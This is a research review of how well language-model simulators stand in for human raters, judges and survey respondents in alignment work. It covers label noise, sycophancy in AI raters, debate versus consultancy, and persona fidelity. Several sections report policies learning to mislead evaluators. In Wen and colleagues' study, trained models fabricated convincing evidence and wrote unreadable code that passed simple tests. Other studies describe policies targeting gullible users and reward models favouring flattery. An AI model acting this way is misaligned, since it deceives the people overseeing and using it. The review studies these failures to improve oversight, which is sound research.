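With human labels, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, it kept rising, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that it was safe to optimize for much longer. The GPT-4 simulation also made choosing the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, although people preferred the results of reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, while the simulator that reproduced the human pattern had the lowest agreement.

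Agreement with a majority vote is a poor test of a simulated rater for this purpose, because the reward model learns from individual labels, including the errors and disagreements that a majority vote removes.

Most of the over-optimization came from randomly flipping labels. Adding the flips to the single GPT-4 prompt was enough to cause it, whereas the varied pool without flips did not show it. But Dubois and colleagues chose to flip 25% of labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that produced over-optimization. The match with human raters is therefore partly a result of that choice, and it doesn't establish that human labels behave like good labels with random flips.

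The best policy trained on the realistic simulator's labels won 43% of human-judged comparisons against Davinci003, no better than the 44% it won before that training. A policy trained on the plain GPT-4 labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. A noisy simulator can help a researcher choose a training method to use later with human labels, but a developer who wants to release the resulting model needs the most accurate labels available.

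### How noise changes training

If a fraction f of labels is reversed at random, a preference that would appear with probability p appears with probability ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½). When f is 25%, a 70–30 preference looks like 60–40. The better answer is still preferred on average, so a reward model with unlimited data would learn the same ranking. But the signal is half as strong, and halving the random error to compensate takes at least four times as many labels. By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels were equivalent to at most about 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels.

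Benchmark accuracy can understate this damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making half of the training labels arbitrary reduced a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 76%. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, but optimization pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand, its accuracy barely changes, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers will often select an overrated one.

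Gao and colleagues found over-optimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so it doesn't require noise. Anything that makes the reward model a poor copy of the rater can cause it, including too few labels or too small a model. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model probably copied GPT-4's very regular choices well enough to avoid a decline over the range tested, though more optimization might have produced one.

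Real label noise also varies across prompts and datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates that about 4% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer and 48% in SHP, both human-labeled datasets. A simulator that reverses labels at a single rate could not match both.

### Policies trained on AI labels

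For developers who only want a good assistant, the evidence for AI feedback is fairly strong. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained otherwise similar policies on human labels and on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then had people judge the results. Because the AI rater tended to favor one position, they showed it each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its answers.

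| Human verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the starting model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In head-to-head comparisons, people had no significant preference between the two policies. The AI rater also didn't need to be much more capable than the policy. When it was the same size, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. Because people made these judgments, they are better evidence than a comparison scored by another language model, but a tie in overall preference can hide differences in what the policies learned. For example, people could like one assistant for its accuracy and another just as much for its flattery.

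Later comparisons are more mixed. In *RLTHF* (2025), policies trained on GPT-4o's labels almost matched those trained on human labels at summarization, with win rates of 59.2% and 60.2%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, they did clearly worse, at 49.2% against 55.7%. The best policies were trained on AI labels combined with targeted human labels for 6% to 7% of the data. They beat the policies trained entirely on human labels, probably because the process also filtered out some noise.

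*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both language-model and human judges to compare a policy trained with automated rewards to the original. The majority of four language-model judges preferred the trained policy in 63% of comparisons and the original in 13%, while people preferred the trained policy in 51% and the original in 9%. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about five times in six with both kinds of judge, but people more often saw no difference. The human evaluation was small and used non-experts, but it suggests that forcing judges to choose can exaggerate an improvement.

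### Where AI and human labels diverge

Newer models still often disagree with humans on individual labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. It agreed with the users 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect the users' inconsistency, which no rater could predict. But the rest matters for training, because a reward model trained on 45,000 human labels predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on 110,000 Gemini labels.

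Simply adding the Gemini labels to the human ones did not help. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining the two. Driss and colleagues got a better reward model than human labels alone produced only after they used a small set of trusted preferences to learn how much weight to give each example. They did not go on to train a policy.

Language models fall further behind human labelers on subjective comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared new labels from both groups with an existing set of carefully made human labels. On uncontroversial pairs, language models agreed with the existing labels 75% of the time, while people working without AI tools agreed 81% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%.

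Simulated raters can disagree with people systematically. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, vagueness or sycophancy. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models to reduce sycophancy might end up with a more sycophantic assistant.

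It is unclear how far this extends. The flattery was heavy-handed, with one answer praising the user's "insightful question" about exercise, and people may be swayed by subtler flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a personal conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues also did not train policies on the two kinds of labels to see which became more sycophantic.

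A reward model may learn to favor sycophancy even when the simulated rater is told not to reward it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma labeled answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Adding a direct penalty for sycophancy made the policy less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

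Reward models can also diverge from people after the labeling is done. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset. Averaged over all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Their overall preference on sycophancy was close to people's, but they favored jargon and vague claims much more than people did. In the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54% of the time. A slight tendency like this may be enough for a reward model to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

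AI raters also miss much of the disagreement among people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting how annotators would disagree. Most leading models now have such training, so more capable models may simulate human raters less realistically. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that this disagreement often reflects people's differing values, and that merging their ratings into a single label gives a policy the same reward for a decisive answer whether people agree or are split.

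AlpacaFarm's random label flips restore the amount of variation in human labels, but not the consistent differences between raters. Williams and colleagues showed that if 2% of users reliably reward harmful advice, a policy can learn to recognize and target them. If a simulated rater instead reverses 2% of its labels at random, the labels are just as noisy, but the policy has no distinct group of users to target.

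## Human and simulated judges who must spot wrong answers

Simulated judges are easier to test than simulated raters. When a question has a known answer, researchers can score people and language models on the same scale and check whether the two make the same mistakes.

### Training on a stand-in, testing on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, investigated whether training makes a model better at passing off wrong answers as right ones. They distinguished three rewards:

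- The *true reward* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The *training reward* is an automatic imitation of the human reward, cheap enough to use in training.

If the imitation shares people's weaknesses, a policy that learns to exploit it should fool people too.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. One was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on some input and check the output.

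For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about arguments for answers to QuALITY questions and the other on Arena users' votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they noticed that people mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This test-based reward acts as a simulated judge, though it isn't a language model. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. The true reward predicted people's verdicts less well, with a correlation of only 0.49.

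After training two small models, based on Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, the researchers had people judge the outputs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

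| | Questions, QuALITY reward model | Questions, Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the QuALITY reward model and 18.3 points in programming. With the QuALITY reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance.

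The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting lazy. But those programs were harder to read, which forced the students to rely on tests, and the programs tended to pass simple tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find. In question answering, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer.

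As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imitation reward. This suggests that flaws in the imitation reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

Few experiments test whether a policy that fools a simulated judge also misleads people. If a study stops at the simulated judge, the policy may only have found a quirk of that judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, the policy learned from a stand-in and then misled people who had played no part in its training. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on simulated customers and tested them on real ones, but their human study compared two trained chatbots with each other. Wen and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, which is necessary to show that training made things worse.

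### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. (Carroll also co-wrote the study of gameable users.) During policy training, neither question-answering reward model received the passage, so each scored arguments using only the question and the two possible answers. The policy received only the opening of the passage, cut off at less than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer.

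If a policy can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't recognize it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the version with the Arena reward model, but used a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they hid the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though training no longer made it worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the models read the passage.

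Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article, and that a reward model without the passage imitates that limit. They added that judges in earlier research couldn't read the passages either, that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that nothing in the setup explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotes.

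The critics have the stronger argument on realism. Wen and colleagues' human evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, but the reward model never had access to it, so it was a poor stand-in for them. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. They are still evidence that arguments optimized to convince a stand-in can convince people, because human evaluators accepted them.

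The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

They also didn't repeat the human evaluation with their corrected version. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong, and a rise in accuracy wouldn't reveal that.

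### Debate and consultancy with both kinds of judge

Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced a single model arguing for its own answer. Researchers in *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have tested whether adding an opposing model helps the judge. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions.

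Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debate and consultancy with both human and language-model judges. GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and could read a science-fiction story from QuALITY. The judges could not read the story, so they had to rely on the arguments and on a tool that marked which quotes came from it. In the main human test, 21 people judged 47 questions, each with two possible answers.

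| Accuracy | Human judges | Language-model judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Human and simulated judges ranked the protocols in the same order, and debate improved on having no help by 28 points for both. But debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points with simulated judges and only 10 with people, because consultancy helped the models much less. A researcher who had used only simulated judges would have recommended the right protocol but overestimated its advantage over consultancy by more than a factor of two.

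Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were. Simulated judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a smaller test with people, weaker debaters left judges less accurate, and weaker consultants misled them less. These results support the concern behind Wen and colleagues' experiment, because training one model to win approval is closer to consultancy than to debate.

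Not every result was the same for human and model judges. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate made no difference to people's accuracy but lowered the models' accuracy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges and tested a wider range of tasks. Debate again did better than consultancy. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Because the study had no human judges, it can't show whether people would have gained more from debate on those tasks.

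Those mixed results may depend on how the judge was prepared. In a follow-up, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, weaker models did benefit from debates between more capable ones after the researchers fine-tuned the judges and chose questions of suitable difficulty. But fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate without making it more like a human judge. Khan and colleagues improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by training it on the correct verdicts in debates, but training it to imitate human judges' reasoning made it less accurate.

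### Newer comparisons with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people and language models as judges of disputed factual claims. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, so by this measure the models were almost perfect substitutes for people.

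Simulated judges still often disagreed with people. In debates, those without personas reached the same verdict as people 67.9% of the time. If both are wrong about 30% of the time and they disagree on 32% of verdicts, then both are wrong together on about 14%, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent. By this rough calculation, the model shares only about half of people's mistakes, so if a policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes, many of its exploits would fail on people.

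Giving the simulated judges human personas raised their accuracy after debate to about 78%. This was higher than people's accuracy, which made the judges worse stand-ins for people. The personas also didn't improve the judges' agreement with people.

The largest recent comparison gave less consistent results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from humans and more than 75,000 from language models on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments, and then chose again.

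| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A researcher simulating this study could have concluded that debate helps, does nothing or does serious harm, depending on which model played the judge. Debate also looked clearly better than consultancy for people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49% with a consultant. But Claude Sonnet 4 got worse under both, with no significant difference between debate and consultancy.

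The human result is also less secure than it looks in the table. The people assigned to debate started below chance, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. After reading the arguments, they were 9 points more accurate than those who had a consultant, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

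### What a weaker model shares with a less informed person

Researchers use simulated judges because nobody can yet test how people will supervise an AI far more capable than they are. A weak model supervising a strong one serves as an analogy. The analogy works best when the supervisor's disadvantage is that it hasn't read a document, because a model that hasn't read a story is ignorant of it in much the same way as a person who hasn't. Khan and colleagues' models scored close to chance without help, so they had probably not memorized the answers.

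Using weaker models as judges works less well for general knowledge. Carro and colleagues picked topics that most people know little about, but their stronger judge models answered at least 85% of the questions correctly before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. These models are weaker than the debater, yet they already know most of what it could tell them. To make the judges more like misinformed people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Its instructions told it both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if given strong reasons, so it may have kept the false belief just because it was following the first instruction.

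Weak models and people are also misled by different things. Khan and colleagues' simulated judges favored longer arguments, were influenced by the order of the answers, and sometimes accepted quotes that the tool had marked as unverified. The simulated judges were overconfident, while people were underconfident. The researchers also rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, based on how often simulated judges chose their side. Two of the weaker debaters were 139 points apart, so the simulated judges should prefer the higher-rated one about 69% of the time, but the two produced very similar results with human judges.

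People's mistakes often had more ordinary causes. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong human verdict and found that inattention contributed to a quarter of those in debates. In consultancies, the judge usually couldn't get a misleading consultant to reveal the key evidence. Trusting the consultant too much contributed to only 14% of the errors. If a simulated judge is wrong as often as people are, but because it prefers long answers, it would teach a policy to write long answers, even though leaving something out might be what misleads a hurried person.

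Combining verdicts also seems to help human judges more than simulated ones. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining the verdicts of up to six people and giving more weight to confident ones. Combining repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo added only about 4 points. Carro and colleagues found that voting helped people, but that seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly better than three. A vote can cancel out people's mistakes because different people make different ones, but it helps less with copies of one model, which tend to repeat the same mistakes.

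A simulated judge may be too lenient when the person it replaces knows more than the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public-procurement disputes. GPT-4o gave the answers higher marks than the official examiners did. It roughly agreed with them about style and language but overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. A policy trained on GPT-4o's marks could score well by writing polished prose that gets the law wrong.

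## How well a persona prompt represents real people

To make a simulated user or judge less generic, researchers usually give it a *persona prompt*, a description of the person it should act as. Williams and colleagues used such descriptions to make one language model simulate both gullible and independent users. Most of the evidence on how well persona prompts work comes from survey research, where researchers can ask people and their simulated counterparts the same questions.

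### Ways to build a simulated person

The simplest persona is a list of demographic facts, such as a 58-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18. The list specifies which group the model should imitate, but everyone who fits it gets the same prompt. A long interview or life story adds what distinguishes a person from the rest of the group, including details no questionnaire would cover. A *digital twin* imitates one specific person, often based on their answers to earlier questionnaires, which cover attitudes and abilities more systematically than a conversation does.

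All of these methods only add text to the model's input. Fine-tuning instead trains the model itself on human answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies that were not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on many people's answers and then give it one person's interview.

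A simulated group can match a real one in its average, its spread, its subgroups or its individual members. Suppose 100 people, half old and half young, rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 7. Half of each age group answers 2 and the other half 6.

- A simulator that answers 4 for everyone gets the average right but has no spread.
- A simulator that answers 2 for the old and 6 for the young gets the average and the spread right but invents a difference between age groups.
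- A simulator that hands out the 2s and 6s at random within each age group gets all of that right, but can't tell you which people trust the chatbot.

The average may be enough to estimate how popular an answer is, but a researcher looking for a small minority of people that a chatbot could exploit needs to know how much people's answers vary, especially at the extremes.

### What an interview adds

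The best evidence for detailed personas comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 played each participant, using different amounts of information about them. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

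The table shows how often the simulations gave the same answer as the participant on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and how well they predicted scores on five personality traits.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Correlation on personality |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | – |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 |
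| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

Prompts with only demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. With people's interview and survey answers, accuracy rose two thirds of the way from that baseline to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Much of this gain doesn't require a full interview, since deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

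Fine-tuning improved the results a little further. Park and colleagues gave a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, the interview and survey answers and trained it on other participants' answers to the target questions. It reached 75.2%. With the same training but only demographic information, it reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit came from knowing more about the person.

An earlier version of this study is well known for reporting that simulated people were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers two weeks later. It is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation on the revised study's numbers.

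Adding the interview and survey answers also didn't improve predictions of what people did with money in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by an average of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. This exception is worrying for alignment research, which often needs to know how people act on a chatbot's advice and not just how they answer a survey.

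### Predicting the results of experiments

Even simple personas can help predict experimental results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. They had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate how a representative sample would respond to the materials in each condition, and used the difference between the conditions' average responses as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, matching or beating human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

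A correlation of 0.85 means that the simulation was good at telling large effects from small ones. It doesn't measure whether the effects were the right size, because a simulator that multiplied every real effect by five would have a correlation of 1. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in their five experiments. When the simulation used the interview and survey answers, its effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. When it used only demographics, they were 8.2 times too large. In one experiment, the demographic simulation produced a significant effect where people showed none.

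These multiples are rough because they come from only five experiments. But a researcher who used such a simulation to decide how many people to recruit would recruit far too few.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, including personality and cognitive tests. They later invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. The main twins used GPT-4.1.

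The researchers scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's answer, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a 7-point scale scored 0.83. They also measured the correlation between the twins' and people's answers on each of 164 outcomes, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
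|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding all those answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It did help the twins capture differences between people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' averages also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as inaccurate as asking only ten people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

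The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, also tested digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Their answers tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

The results are worse still for simple demographic personas. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' estimates of each group's answers were less accurate than the survey's overall average. Errors were larger for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. The models overstated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others.

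A simulation can also look reliable simply because it keeps giving the same result. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarizes a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran in three weekly waves, with people and with simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When the researchers created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, the simulated surveys passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, compared with 87% for people. But average agreement with people was below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions.

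### How both sets of results can be true

Hewitt and colleagues' success is compatible with Pew's failure because Hewitt and colleagues tested effect fidelity, while Pew tested level fidelity. A simulator that overstates everyone's trust by the same amount can still reproduce the effect of a treatment on trust, even though it gets the level of trust wrong. Jahn and colleagues' result has a similar explanation, since a bias that comes from the model itself recurs every week.

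The disagreement between Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues is harder to explain, since both gave a model a great deal of information about each person. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the General Social Survey, whereas Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, so bland answers near the middle of the scale scored well. The difference in what they asked probably matters more. A person's views on family and religion are a natural guide to their other answers on the General Social Survey, but a poor guide to how they would react to a new hiring algorithm. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their personas helped with attitudes but not with economic games.

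Election polls show a similar divide. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the academic results show the same pattern.

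If a model gives every member of a group that group's most likely answer, the simulated people will be too alike within each group, and the differences between groups can be exaggerated. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. The simulation would show 100% and 0%, turning a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. If support were 70% and 60%, the simulation would show 100% support in both parties, erasing the difference. Real models are less extreme, but this tendency would explain why Pew found both near-universal answers and exaggerated differences, and why Ratto found that the direction of the error depends on the topic.

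### Why simulated people are too alike

RLHF is one likely reason that persona prompts represent real people imperfectly. It trains models to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer, while a realistic population includes people who are rude, prejudiced or uninterested. *AI-generated survey data*, a research review, cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues which found that RLHF made models' opinions less representative of the public. Another review, *Synthetic respondents*, cites later work which found that RLHF suppressed minority opinions.

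In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were more likely than those of their human counterparts to describe people as fair and trustworthy, and less likely to describe targeted advertising as intrusive. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no persona than to those of the people they imitated. Peng and colleagues can't tell how much of these differences comes from assistant training and how much from the text the model originally learned from.

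Stereotyping is the second cause. A model learns how age, party and education tend to go with opinions, so it can rely too heavily on those cues. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulation, a single underlying dimension accounted for 43% of the variation in attitudes, compared with 14% among the participants. The simulated people's opinions were much too closely correlated, so someone's view on taxes, for example, would predict their view on religion much better than it does in real life.

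More personal information helps considerably. Adding the interview and survey answers lowered the figure from 43% to 24% and raised the spread of answers from 70% of the human spread to 87%. Park and colleagues' richest personas also agreed with the actual person more often than with a demographic stereotype of that person. How much the added information helps depends on the model, since the older GPT-4o lost little spread even with demographics alone.

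### Knowing too much

A language model is trained on far more text than the person it imitates has read, and a persona prompt doesn't remove what it learned. Peng and colleagues put factual questions, for example about fees and surcharges, to people and to models prompted to imitate them. The models tended to show perfect knowledge, even though their prompts included the person's results on 85 questions testing cognitive ability.

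The twins were also too rational, except on familiar experiments. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but none in a new experiment designed to test the same tendency. Testing a simulator only on famous psychology experiments would therefore overstate how well it reproduces human error.

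Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and found that adding interviews and survey answers reduced seven of them by 46% to 64%. The exception was excessive rationality in the economic games, which the added data did least to correct. Fine-tuning on human choices didn't correct it either, because the model became too generous instead of too calculating.

### Personas that fade

A survey is an easy test of a persona because the simulator only has to answer set questions. In a conversation, it also has to stay in character. As the conversation grows, the persona prompt makes up a smaller share of the text the model is responding to. A simulated user who starts out suspicious may gradually become as polite and reasonable as the model normally is.

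A simulator that scores well on the General Social Survey could still lose its persona during a conversation. A researcher can check for this by asking the simulator the same questions about its background and beliefs early and late in the conversation, without adding them to the conversation. If the answers change, the persona may have faded. But a person's beliefs can also change for good reasons during a conversation, so questions about the fixed facts of someone's life are a more reliable test than questions about their opinions.

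### Simulating someone vulnerable or gullible

None of these studies selected participants because they were gullible, lonely or in crisis, so we mostly have to infer how well a persona prompt imitates such people. How well it does so also depends on the kind of harm.

In deception experiments, the most serious problem is probably the model's excess knowledge. A simulated customer who knows how airline fees work will catch a chatbot lying about them, and the researcher will conclude that the lie is harmless. Telling the model to be gullible doesn't give it the beliefs of someone unfamiliar with the fees, and may make it accept everything, including lies that almost anyone would notice. Similarly, when Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, it almost never gave that belief up. Withholding information from the model, as Khan and colleagues did with their judges, can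 simulate ignorance of a particular document but not of general knowledge.

The loss of variety matters most when researchers want to estimate how many people are at risk. Suppose susceptibility to flattery follows a bell curve and the most susceptible 2% of people would reward harmful advice. If a simulation gets the average right but has only 70% of the human spread, as Park and colleagues' demographic personas did on survey questions, 0.17% of the simulated people would be that susceptible. With 87% of the spread, the figure would be 0.9%. A researcher could simulate hundreds of users without including any of the highly susceptible people on whom Williams and colleagues' argument depends.

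Stereotyping is the main danger when researchers deliberately write vulnerable personas. A prompt that describes someone as a lonely, recovering addict may produce a simulated user who mentions loneliness in every message and agrees with whatever the chatbot suggests. Real people in that position might hide the addiction, argue with the chatbot or behave like anyone else most of the time. The caricature would make an assistant look more harmful than it is and make vulnerable users too easy for it to recognize.

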